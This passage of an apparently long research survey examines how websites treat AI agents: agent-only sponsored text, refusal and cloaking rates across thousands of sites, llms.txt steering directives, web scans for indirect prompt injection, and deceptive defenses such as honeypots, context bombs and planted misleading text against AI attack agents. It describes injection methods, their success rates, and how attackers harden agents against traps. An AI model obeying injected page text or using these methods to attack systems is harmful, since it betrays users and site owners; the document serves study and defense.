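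Competitors, regulators and readers can challenge an ordinary ad because they can see it, but they are much less likely to come across one that only agents receive. This difference weakens the argument that agents already receive ordinary ads, though the argument has some force because a model can pick up marketing claims from any page. TIME could remove the difference by showing people the same text or linking to an archive of its agent ads. That would answer the charge of secrecy, but critics could still object to advertising designed to shape a chatbot's answers.

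The label also protects users only if it reaches them. Lane points out that many AI systems split long pages into pieces and retrieve only those that seem relevant to a question. The label is at the top of the ad, and Marketing Brew describes a second notice at the end, so a piece from the middle could contain the bank's claims without either notice and appear to be TIME's own reporting. An AI company could solve this by recognizing the markers around the ad and attaching the label to every piece. According to Lane, no AI company had said it did this as of August 2026.

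Lane does not test how often labels get lost, and systems that read the whole page would not lose them. Mobian could measure how often this happens, because it already asks AI search engines the questions in its ads. It could publish how often the answers repeat an advertiser's claims and how often they disclose that the claims came from an ad.

AI companies may eventually decide whether their systems accept agent ads. Rob Derow of BCG X, the technology arm of Boston Consulting Group, told Digiday that the biggest risk for publishers was the lack of rules. If AI companies decide that agent ads are cloaking, they could penalize the pages that carry them or make them less effective. TIME's journalism might then lose visibility in AI answers along with the ads, which would defeat the purpose of making its pages easier for agents to read.

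## Large-scale comparisons of what live websites serve to agents and browsers

The staged demonstrations and TIME's advertisements show that a site can send agents a different page, but not how many sites do. To find out, researchers have requested pages from thousands of live websites under different names and compared the responses. The first studies counted refusals. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues also compared the text of the pages that sites sent.

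### Early counts of refusals

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024 with an automated Chrome browser. They repeated each visit under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. Anthropic did not publish its crawlers' IP addresses at the time, so a site that wanted to block them would probably identify them by name. The team counted a site as blocking if it served the page to the browser but returned an error or a block page to visits under the crawler names.

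By this measure, 1,433 sites (14%) blocked both names. Another 1,487 sites blocked the automated browser even when it used Chrome's name, so the team could not test them. Excluding those sites, the share that blocked both names is 17%.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports a similar test on news sites. In that test, 24.8% of about 2,900 reputable news sites refused ClaudeBot, as did 25.6% of about 570 sites known for misinformation. Only 16.9% of the reputable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites refused both ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, so counting only sites that refuse both, as Liu did, gives a much lower figure than counting all sites that refuse ClaudeBot.

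Both teams recorded whether a site served the page. Neither checked whether the page it served had the same content as the browser's copy.

### How the page comparison works

Chen and colleagues requested each page 18 times within one to two minutes. The first and last requests used Chrome's name. The 16 in between, sent in random order, were one more as Chrome and 15 under other names. Eight of the 15 used the names of AI clients: three on-demand fetchers, two AI search crawlers and three training crawlers. The others included Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers, Firefox, a common programming tool and a research bot with a name no site would recognize. Every request copied Chrome's encryption settings and other headers, so the requests differed only in the name, except that one client also asked for Markdown.

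The team extracted the main text of each copy and split it into overlapping sequences of five words. The difference D between two copies is the share of their distinct sequences that appear in only one copy. If two copies contain 1,000 distinct sequences between them and have 900 in common, D is 0.10.

Call the first and last Chrome copies B₁ and B₂, and the copy sent to an AI name A. The displacement of A is then

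displacement = min[D(B₁,A), D(B₂,A)] − D(B₁,B₂)

The first term is the difference between A and whichever browser copy it resembles more. The formula subtracts the second term, page churn, as Lindorfer's team did for malware. The table shows the calculation for two invented pages.

| | Hotel page | News homepage |
|---|---|---|
| D(B₁,B₂), the page churn | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| D(B₁,A) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| D(B₂,A) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
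| Displacement | 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.33 − 0.35 = −0.02 |

The agent's copy and the first browser copy differ more for the news homepage than for the hotel page. But the two browser copies of the news homepage differ from each other just as much, so only the hotel page suggests different treatment.

Displacement is a poor measure of short additions to long pages. If a site adds 60 words to a 5,000-word page, D rises by only about 0.01. The team therefore also counted the words in sentences that appeared in A but in neither browser copy, and subtracted the number of new words that normally appear between two browser visits. This second measure covered hidden text as well as visible text.

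The third Chrome request served as a control. It was an ordinary browser visit, so any difference it showed was a false alarm. The team used half the sites to choose thresholds that would flag at most 1% of sites on this request, then tested them on the other half, where the false-alarm rate was 0.9%. A copy counted as altered if its displacement was above 0.05 or if its number of extra words exceeded a limit, which ranged from 8 to 16 depending on how much the page changed by itself.

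Counting every difference in text greatly overstates how many sites treat AI agents differently. When the team flagged any copy whose text differed from the first Chrome copy, it flagged 7.2% of sites for the control request and 7.7% to 8.9% for requests under AI names. Most of these differences came from rotating headlines and advertisements.

To check that the stricter method could still find real differences, the team built 1,480 test pages and changed most of them only for requests that used an AI name. The method found 97% of the changes, compared with the 25% it would have found using displacement alone, and flagged none of the unmodified pages. It did worst on the smallest deletions, finding 42%. It found every planted instruction to an AI, but the team had written those instructions with the kinds of phrases its detector looked for, so it probably does less well on unfamiliar wording.

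### How often sites refused AI names

The team started from a ranking of the 10,000 most popular web domains. Many of these don't lead to an ordinary page, and some refused requests from Chrome. After excluding these and merging domains that belonged to the same site, such as a search engine's national versions, the team had 4,705 sites to compare. It requested each site's homepage and up to two other pages, and counted a site once if any of them showed a difference.

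A request counted as refused if it received an error, a block or challenge page, or no reply within 25 seconds, but Chrome could open the same page. The table gives the refusal rates for requests from a university network.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
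| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| Python's "requests" tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |

Between 17.7% and 27.8% of sites refused each of the eight AI names. The highest refusal rates were for training crawlers. Between 17.7% and 21.2% of sites refused each of the three on-demand fetchers.

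Sites let in an unknown bot far more often than a well-known one, so most of these refusals depended on the bot's name. But sites refused the fake Googlebot and the Python tool about as often as the AI fetchers. Many sites apparently keep a list of names they recognize as automated and have recently added AI names to it, and few seem to have singled out AI.

When the team requested the flagged pages again four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals and 90% of the altered pages recurred for requests using AI names. Of the 41 pages that the control request had flagged by chance, only five were flagged again.

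The rates for AI names were lower from other places, at 13.4% to 22.7% on a home internet line and 6.6% to 16.4% from a data center in Australia. These figures cover only the homepages of a smaller group of sites, so part of the drop comes from checking fewer pages. The team also had to exclude any site that refused Chrome from the same location. This probably removed many of the strictest sites, so the low data-center rates don't imply that sites trust data centers.

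Shoppers and travelers would notice refusals most. In the sample, 37% of travel sites and 29% of online shops refused fetchers, compared with 12% of software and documentation sites. The sample included only 83 travel sites, but the unknown bot's results fit the same pattern. About 18% of travel sites refused that bot, so many of them seem to refuse automated visitors in general.

Less popular sites refused on-demand fetchers less often. In a sample of 6,000 domains ranked between 10,000 and one million, 2,047 gave usable results. Of these, 7.8% to 10.9% refused on-demand fetchers, but about 20% or more still refused training crawlers. An agent is therefore less likely to be refused when a user asks about a small local business than about a large retailer.

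Refusals may well have grown in the two years between Liu and colleagues' figure of 14% and ClaudeBot's 27.8%, but the size of any increase can't be determined by comparing the two. Liu and colleagues counted a site as blocking only if it blocked two names, included sites they could not test, and used one page per site.

### The role of Cloudflare and Akamai

Cloudflare and Akamai carried the traffic of 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. In most of those refusals, the visitor received the company's own block or challenge page, so the company had enforced the rule even where the site's owner had chosen it.

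Among sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which looks like general filtering of automated traffic. Among sites behind Cloudflare, only 0.9% refused the unknown bot but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, a difference large enough to suggest a rule that blocks particular bots by name.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues estimated how many popular sites used Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" setting. They determined the setting for 1,875 sites that use Cloudflare, and 107 of them (5.7%) had it turned on. Chen and colleagues' higher rate in 2026 suggests that more Cloudflare customers now block AI bots by name, but it covers every kind of refusal, not just this setting.

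Few site owners seem to have made a separate decision about agents. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers. A publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of training data may therefore have unintentionally blocked its readers' assistants too.

Intermediaries' settings could quickly change what websites serve to agents. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare divides AI traffic into search, training and agents, and puts both ChatGPT-User and browsing agents in the last group. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertising on new domains. Such a default can produce thousands of refusals that no site owner considered.

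### Refusals that robots.txt does not mention

A site's robots.txt file was a poor guide to whether its server would refuse a fetcher. In Chen's data, 88% of the refusals of on-demand fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude them, and 62% of the sites that did exclude a fetcher served it anyway. Sites that served a fetcher they had excluded aren't necessarily inconsistent, because robots.txt relies on visitors to comply voluntarily.

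Liu and colleagues found an even larger gap, with only 35 of the 1,433 sites that blocked both Anthropic names also restricting them in robots.txt. Reputable news sites were more consistent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 47% of those that blocked both names also excluded both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both.

Robots.txt may affect what an obedient agent reads more than any block does. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites used the file to exclude ChatGPT-User, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did, so obeying it could tilt an agent's reading toward unreliable sources. Active refusals of ClaudeBot were about equally common in the two groups and would not have that effect.

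### Refusing an impostor and refusing an agent

The researchers' requests carried the names of AI companies' bots but did not come from those companies, which a site could have detected by checking the IP address. To test how sites treat a genuine fetcher, Chen and colleagues had Claude's own fetch tool request 326 pages. Its requests used the name Claude-User and came from Anthropic's published IP addresses.

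Of these pages, 180 had refused the team's imitation. Claude's real fetcher retrieved 77% of them. It did not try to open another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. It also retrieved 95% of 60 pages that had served the imitation. Since 17.7% of sites refused the imitation, these results suggest that the real fetcher would fail on about 4% of popular sites, mostly because it follows opt-outs. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate for pages to a count of sites.

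Most sites were therefore refusing an unproven claim to be Claude. The genuine fetcher most likely got in because of its address, but its software also differed from the imitation's, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. It also doesn't show how the sites would have treated ChatGPT's or Perplexity's fetchers.

The team also measured how much access a visitor loses by giving an AI name. It used 1,028 sites that it could reach with every combination of software and network, and compared each visit with one by a full Chrome browser. Of these sites, 10.4% refused a simple program even when it gave Chrome's name, because some sites reject anything that isn't a full browser. When a full browser gave the name ChatGPT-User, 19.3% refused it. When the simple program switched from an AI name to Chrome's, 61% of its refusals disappeared, or 69% on the home internet line.

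Chen and colleagues read this as a penalty for honesty, since an agent that declares itself loses pages it would get under a browser's name. The experiment supports a narrower claim. A program that calls itself ChatGPT-User from an unlisted address is impersonating another agent, and sites have long turned away fake Googlebots for the same reason. The closest stand-in for an honest newcomer is the unknown research bot, which used a name nobody else owned. 5.7% of sites refused it, compared with 0.5% for Firefox. That gap is real, but much smaller than the loss the paper attributes to declaring an AI identity, which is a fifth to a quarter of sites. The gap would presumably widen as a new agent became well known, unless the agent could also prove its identity, for example with a signature.

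### How often the content differed

Altered pages were far less common than refusals. Requests using AI names received different content on 3.2% to 4.6% of sites, compared with 2.9% for the unknown bot, so only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points were specific to AI names. Sites sent shortened or substituted pages to the unknown bot about as often as to the AI names, usually because they had a simpler version for anything that wasn't a browser.

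The small remainder came mainly from prerendering and text added to the page. Prerendering appeared on up to 0.6% of sites for AI names and 0.1% for the unknown bot. Added text was up to 0.7 percentage points more common for AI names.

To find text written for AI readers, the team used a small language model to sort the added passages. The model flagged 177 sites, but most of the passages were block notices or sign-in requests. The team read every passage the model had marked as written for AI, sponsored or giving instructions, plus any that mentioned AI or sponsorship. Four sites remained, fewer than one in a thousand. Two sent documentation written for coding agents, one put an introduction for AI readers before its documentation, and the fourth was the news publisher with the bank's sponsored text. Searching only for suspicious phrases would have found one of the four.

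The pages that sites returned when asked for Markdown contained somewhat more text addressed to AI systems. On 19 sites, the Markdown version included such text where the ordinary page did not, mostly to point AI systems to an index or explain what the version was for. Three of these sites tried to steer the model. Two were documentation sites that asked it to trust the page over what it learned in training, and the third was a company's site that told AI assistants how to describe the company and which categories not to put it in.

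None of the four sites sent hidden commands to steal data or hijack a task. The more common problem for today's agents is that a site refuses to serve them the page. In the team's tests with six models, block pages raised the share of materially different answers by 83 to 100 percentage points. That result is based on 38 refused pages, but it was similar for every model.

### Files addressed to language models

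Site owners can try to influence AI readers openly, without cloaking, through an llms.txt file. Chen and colleagues found such a file on 1,144 of the 6,648 popular domains that returned a page, or 17%. About 70 of the files included text meant to steer models, such as requests to prefer the site's own pages over outside sources.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that maintains a public archive of web pages, analyzed a much larger set of 584,107 files in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). About two thirds of the files came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone had generated 41%. A search for known phrases found mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files and promotional instructions in 102. Ten files seemed to contain outright prompt injections, but staff who read them found only four genuine ones: a security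 researcher's labeled test, two that asked the model to act as a catgirl or a dog, and a joke about crawler logs.

Those shares are much lower than the share for popular sites, but the methods differ. Common Crawl matched a fixed list of phrases and warns that it will have missed others, while Chen's team used a language model to pick out steering sentences. Large companies may also write their own files more often than the small sites that rely on a template.

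In the steering experiment described earlier, 56.9% of answers agreed with the directive when it was left in the file, and 50.0% agreed when the researchers removed it. Many answers may have agreed even without the directive because the rest of a site already makes the same points. A warning that the text was untrusted lowered agreement to 53.5% with the directive and 46.8% without it. When there was no warning, the directive's effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 percentage points.

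The effect also depends on a model receiving the file, which seems to be rare. Qian, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026). In one set of 137,210 domains, about 38,000 had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those recorded no requests for it in May 2026. In a separate test, 15 AI tools each opened a page three times on a site that had the file, and none requested the file unprompted. Neither sample represents the whole web, but most of these directives probably don't reach any model at present.

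Qian's team also ran a small experiment on what could happen if tools did start reading the files. It gave a model the same ordinary evidence each time and varied only the file. When the file contained text designed to mislead, 21 of 24 answers adopted the attacker's goal. When the team removed the file's prose and left only its links, no answers were known to adopt that goal, though one was unclear. The published directives that Chen's team tested were much milder, which may explain why their effect was much smaller. A tool that needs llms.txt only as a map of the site could keep the links and discard the rest.

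### Scans for injected text

Two other projects searched far more of the web than Chen and colleagues did, but looked at only one copy of each page. Both used Common Crawl's archive, whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages.

Google published the first, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, promotion of the site's own business, and attempts to keep AI readers away, such as one that directed them to a page that never finished loading. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments.

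Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the one from November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches for false positives, such as tutorials. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, across 285 of nearly 25 million hosts. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

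More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt the AI reader, usually with instructions to produce random or meaningless output. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 1,500 to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Site operators wrote most of the injections, and about 87% were invisible to people. The team found copies of some of the affected pages from a year earlier, and nearly two thirds of those already contained an injection.

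About 3,100 of the injections were meant to detect AI visitors. For example, a form might include a hidden request for any AI filling it in to use a certain word, which the site can then look for in submissions to identify agents. This method works even though every visitor gets the same page.

Few of the injections worked. The team tested 100 of them on 13 models in four formats, asking each model to summarize the page. When the page came as plain text, the models followed the injection 3.9% of the time on average, and the smallest models 8% of the time. Including the page's code lowered the average to 1.1%, partly because the code showed that the text was hidden. But about a fifth of the runs with the code failed outright, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the lower figure overstates the models' resistance. Still, converting pages to plain text seems to remove information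 that helps models resist injections.

### What a scan under one identity cannot see

Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself as CCBot, so the archive holds whatever sites sent to a crawler with that name. If an archived page contains an instruction to AI systems, a scan of the archive cannot show whether people received it too. Most such text was probably served to everyone, as it was on nearly all the sites where Chen's team found this kind of wording. A scan can therefore measure open injection fairly well but reveals almost nothing about cloaking.

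It also misses whatever a site withholds from CCBot. In Chen's study, 25% of popular sites refused requests made under that name, though fewer may refuse the real crawler. A site can also serve special text only to other visitors, such as one company's on-demand fetcher. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would not include injections that a site sends only to particular agents.

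One part of their study came close to a comparison. In January 2026 they used an automated Chrome browser to reopen the pages that had injections in ordinary page elements, and about a third of those injections were gone. Some sites might have been hiding the text from the automated browser, so the team also checked pages by hand in a normal browser window. But the archive's copies were three months old by then, and job listings expire and pages get edited in that time. A paired fetch avoids this problem because it takes the two copies only a minute or two apart.

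Searching for phrases can also miss omissions and false statements. An article without its last ten paragraphs contains no suspicious words, and neither does a page with a false biography, like the one in SPLX's demonstration. Detecting these changes requires comparing the text with another copy, so repeating the phrase search under a second identity would not be enough.

### What the paired comparison could still miss

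The most important gap in Chen's study is that it could miss sites that target only verified fetchers, because those sites would have sent the researchers' imitation fetcher an ordinary page. The team could check for this only with Claude's fetcher, on 326 pages, and that test was mainly about access. The four sites found to serve agent-only text are therefore a minimum count.

The study also gave sites little behavior to react to. The main comparison used a program that requested a page and left without scrolling, typing or clicking, and it didn't cover login, shopping cart or search pages. It would have missed a shop that changes what it offers at checkout only after a visitor has behaved like an agent for a minute.

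The method can also miss price changes, even when the prices appear as text. Changing one price on a 1,000-word page affects only about five word sequences, well below the threshold for displacement. The count of added words would not help much, because it ignores sentences that mostly match the browser's copy. The method doesn't examine images either, so it would miss a different product picture served to an agent that works from screenshots.

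All the measurements come from about one week in October 2026, and two of the three networks were in the same country, whose national filter blocked some sites. A gap of four or five days between visits is long enough to show that a refusal wasn't a temporary fault, but too short to show whether agent-only pages are becoming more common or to catch a campaign that runs for a few days around a product launch or an election.

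## Experiments in which defenders mislead attacking AI agents

Some defenders now feed false leads to suspected AI agents, because attackers use agents to break into networks and scrapers use them to copy websites. Much of this work adapts older tools such as honeypots, which are fake systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and honeytokens or canaries, which are fake passwords, keys or files that raise an alert when someone uses or opens them.

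Some newer defenses change what a visitor receives after it behaves suspiciously, much as a cloaking site does. Others show every visitor the same material and rely on people not seeing it or not acting on it. This approach needs no detector, but it can also affect agents that are not attacking the site.

### Defenses that identify the visitor first

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, an early system that uses indirect prompt injection for defense. Mantis adds fake services to a real machine, such as a badly configured file server or a login page with an obvious flaw. If a visitor exploits the flaw, the service's next reply contains instructions that an AI agent will read but a person normally won't see. The instructions either keep the agent busy with pointless tasks or lead it to give the defender control of the attacker's machine.

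Mantis responds to any visitor that attacks, whether or not it is an AI, so ordinary users should never receive the hidden text. The defense worked better when it waited, because agents were easier to redirect once they seemed to be making progress. Mantis was more than 95% effective in tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A test counted as a success only if the attack failed and the agent did what the hidden text asked. All four models are now at least two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

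Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested a similar idea on newer attackers. Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's code, predicts where intruders will probe, and plans fake pages and credentials. If a visitor then opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or sends attack code to a predicted weak spot, a program called a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

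Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 vulnerable applications without the defense and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, compromised 20 of the 40 without the defense and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 applications not used in designing the defense, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 without it to none with it.

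On the isolated copies, ARTEX's attacks succeeded against 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, so the defense often diverted a working attack instead of preventing it. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than half a minute, and an attack that succeeded before then would have reached the real application.

Roh and colleagues compared their system only with having no defense, so the experiment does not show that deceiving an attacker works better than blocking it. Blocking every visitor the router identified might have worked as well. Unlike a block, though, deception led ARTEX to report a planted secret to its operator as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across two versions of the defense.

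Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in March 2025, applies the same principle to crawlers that ignore a site's rules for crawlers. When Cloudflare suspects such a crawler, it adds hidden links to a maze of AI-generated pages. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, so the maze wastes the crawler's time without spreading misinformation. Because people can't see the links, a visitor that follows several of them is almost certainly a bot, which helps Cloudflare recognize it elsewhere. The announcement gave no figures on how much time crawlers lost or how many harmless visitors got the links. The maze would also do little against an on-demand fetcher that opens one page and leaves.

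### Text planted for any agent to find

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes CHeaT, a tool that plants misleading text where an intruder is likely to look, such as in logs, configuration files and the code of web pages. It does this without trying to identify the visitor. Some of the text makes valuable systems seem uninteresting, some is bait that reveals an agent's presence, and some is meant to stop the agent or waste its time. Most of the 15 techniques use false information rather than instructions. Wrapping the text in explicit instructions usually made it less effective, because the models often detected the manipulation.

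The team first tested individual texts on three attack systems (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal), each with four models. The texts' average success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. A text counted as successful if its false statement entered the agent's notes, whether or not the attack then failed.

A second test used complete attacks. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked 11 practice machines three times with ten planted texts and three times without. It broke into seven of the undefended machines at least once, but never into a defended one. The paper reports a 100% success rate for the defense on all 11 machines. But on three of them, the agent neither broke in nor gained full control even without the defense, so those three can't show whether the defense worked. PentestGPT also failed some attacks because it got the syntax of commands wrong, and a more competent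 agent would be a harder test.

In *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit, a company that sells security canaries, tried to stop attacking agents with a short text it calls a "context bomb." The text mentions a subject that the model's safety training or its provider's filter does not allow, so an agent that reads it may stop working. Tracebit hid the text in a fake secret in an Amazon cloud account built for the experiment, which held about 300 resources. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and the results cover 152 runs.

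| What the agent achieved | No decoy | Decoy with a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one of ten possible attacks | 91% | 15% |

The undefended accounts contained no decoys, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of finding a decoy. An ordinary decoy is unlikely to have caused such a large drop, though. Tracebit had also screened many candidate texts and kept the ones that worked, so an untested text would probably do worse.

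The results for individual models are less certain than the averages. Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of undefended runs and in none of the defended ones. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each condition. When an event never occurs in n runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, so Opus might still succeed in up to 20% of defended runs.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), published in October, reports a larger test with 773 runs and seven models. This time the undefended accounts contained ordinary canaries, which fixed the problem with the earlier comparison. Tracebit added nine new traps, such as false reports and services that waste an agent's time. Agents achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries and in 13 of 70 with all nine traps. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's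 block, so this result does not depend on the models' safety rules.

The effect varied greatly by model. With the combined traps, four of the seven models failed in all 40 of their runs, but OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten. A false report that described real targets as decoys, used alone, cut the four weaker models' successes from 39 of 40 runs to 2.

### Hiding content from scrapers

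*WebCloak* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense meant to protect website images from AI scrapers. Scraping agents usually use ordinary software to simplify a page before the model sees it, because the full page is too long for many models to read at once. The average page in the paper's test contained about 332,000 tokens. WebCloak changes the page's code so that this software no longer recognizes the images, and a script in the visitor's browser restores them for display. WebCloak also adds misleading text that people can't see.

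The team used saved copies of 237 pages from 50 popular sites, containing 10,895 images. Leading scraping agents found 88.7% of the images on the original pages and none on the protected ones. More than 90% of the people in a user study noticed no harm to their browsing. The script ran in about 0.05 seconds.

WebCloak is meant to stop people with little or moderate skill who want to scrape cheaply. Its designers assumed that these people might rewrite their prompts but would not rebuild the scraper's software. An agent that works from screenshots sees the same images as a person, although the screenshot-based scrapers the team tested performed poorly. Blind people's screen readers rely on a page's code to find and describe images, so a site would need to check that WebCloak did not shut those users out.

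### Whether agents take bait more often than people

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3, another security company, compares AI attackers with human ones. It is based on a study by three of the company's researchers, Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and records of web traffic, to 21 models. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. They made 10,962 decisions in total, which works out to three passes through the snapshots per model. The human results came from 47 people in an earlier study that used the same kind of test.

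The models marked traps for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. Even when a model's reasoning identified something as a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Models that recognized traps more often were no better at avoiding them.

These figures probably exaggerate how easy the models are to fool. The models also correctly marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people, so they may simply have marked more of everything. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) notes that each model answered a single prompt and had no tools or memory. The models faced no penalty for marking a suspected trap, whereas an agent in a real network might set off an alarm.

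Opus 4.8's results varied greatly with the setting. In Horizon3's test, it recognized nearly all the traps but marked 73% of them for attack. In 80 runs against the defenses built by Roh and colleagues, it never submitted a planted secret as real. Its instructions in those runs told it to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, which may explain some of the difference. Yet the defense stopped most of its attacks, presumably because the model had touched enough decoys for the router to identify it. An agent can therefore reveal itself by examining a decoy, even if it doesn't believe its contents.

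Horizon3 draws a similar conclusion and recommends using decoys mainly to detect AI attackers. In the earlier human study, a decoy made people 22% less likely to go after a real weakness nearby, but the models showed no significant change and often marked both. Tracebit's agents abandoned real targets in October, but they were reading detailed false reports, which are much stronger misdirection than a suspicious file name.

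Both companies sell security products, and their results favor what they sell. Tracebit was testing a technique that it has since added to its products. The academic experiments support the broader claim that decoys can disrupt AI attackers, but nobody outside Tracebit has published a replication of its tests.

### The risk to honest visitors

A defense that misleads hostile agents may also mislead honest ones. A company's own assistant might read a planted file while looking for the cause of a fault, and a shopper's agent might be unable to find the pictures on a protected page. Detectors also make mistakes. Researchers have tested the risk to honest agents much less thoroughly than they have tested the attacks.

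| Defense | When it takes effect | Evidence about honest visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis | After a visitor exploits a decoy | Ordinary use should not trigger it |
| Isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | After a visitor uses a decoy or sends attack code | Never confirmed a harmless crawler as an attacker in 117 runs |
| AI Labyrinth | When Cloudflare suspects an unwanted bot | No published error rate |
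| CHeaT | When any agent reads the text | Placed where it should not disturb people, but not tested on users |
| Context bombs | When any agent reads the decoy | No test with honest agents |
| WebCloak | Whenever the page loads | Over 90% of people noticed no harm |

The crawler in the third column only followed links. It did not log in, search or upload files, all of which look more like an attack than reading does. A visitor whom the router sent to the isolated copy by mistake would stay there indefinitely and might enter an order or message that never reached the real site. Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some errors and keep a way to release people.

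Tracebit replies that an attacker tends to read every secret it can find, while an honest agent usually opens only the one it needs. A defender can also choose texts that stop other companies' models but not the ones its own staff use. Both arguments are plausible, but neither would help a security team whose agent is supposed to inspect every secret in the account. The team could exclude the decoys from the inspection or give the agent a list of them, but an attacker who took over the agent would also get the list.

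Planted text is harder to justify on public websites, because a user's assistant is supposed to read public pages, whereas few honest visitors have a reason to open a fake password in a private account. WebCloak doesn't distinguish between someone copying thousands of images and someone asking an agent to describe one.

### Attackers who adapt

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested whether attackers could protect their agents by warning them about traps. Without a warning, the researchers' traps worked on GPT-4o about 84% of the time. Giving the model relevant passages from the researchers' paper lowered this only to 78%. A stronger warning in the agent's main instructions lowered it to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of the harmless material it read, which would leave it with little information to use. With the same warning, the other three models rejected less of the harmless material,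 between 29% and 44%, but more of the traps worked on them.

The best compromise for GPT-4o combined several detectors by majority vote. The traps still worked 14.2% of the time, and the agent rejected 25% of harmless material. The researchers argue that even this is dangerous for an attacker that meets many traps. If each trap works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n traps works is

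1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.142 and n = 10, the result is 78%. The formula assumes that the agent's response to one trap doesn't affect its response to the next. But an agent that recognized one trap might look more carefully for others, which would lower the chance.

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that a more specific warning can work much better. The researchers had agents running on three open-weight models examine networks that contained well-known, freely available honeypots. The agents identified 19% of the honeypots without help and 97% when the researchers pointed out the known signs of each one and explained how to interpret them. They wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7% of the time. The signs were visible in both cases, but without help the agents seldom took them as evidence of deception.

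These two results are compatible because the honeypots had known, fixed characteristics, whereas CHeaT's texts varied widely and resembled ordinary notes and records. The honeypot test also included only one real service, so the agents might make more mistakes on a network full of unusual but genuine systems. An informed attacker can evidently recognize standard decoys, so defenders have reason to vary theirs.

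Context bombs have a different weakness. Schneier (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that they work only on agents with safety rules, and that attackers will increasingly run models without any. Tracebit had not tested such models by July. Its October traps partly avoid this weakness because they rely on deceiving the agent rather than making it refuse. But Astra succeeded in eight of ten runs, which suggests that better models can get past these traps too, and Tracebit says it finds more capable models harder to deceive.

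Tracebit replies that a trap can be useful even if the attack eventually succeeds. With all nine traps in place, Astra's average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, and the average cost of running the model rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The cost would hardly deter a well-funded attacker, but the delay could matter. Cox (2026) says in *Context bombs* that in an earlier test by the company, the best models did something seriously harmful within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders about eight minutes' warning. Extra time helps only if a person or an automated system responds to the alert.

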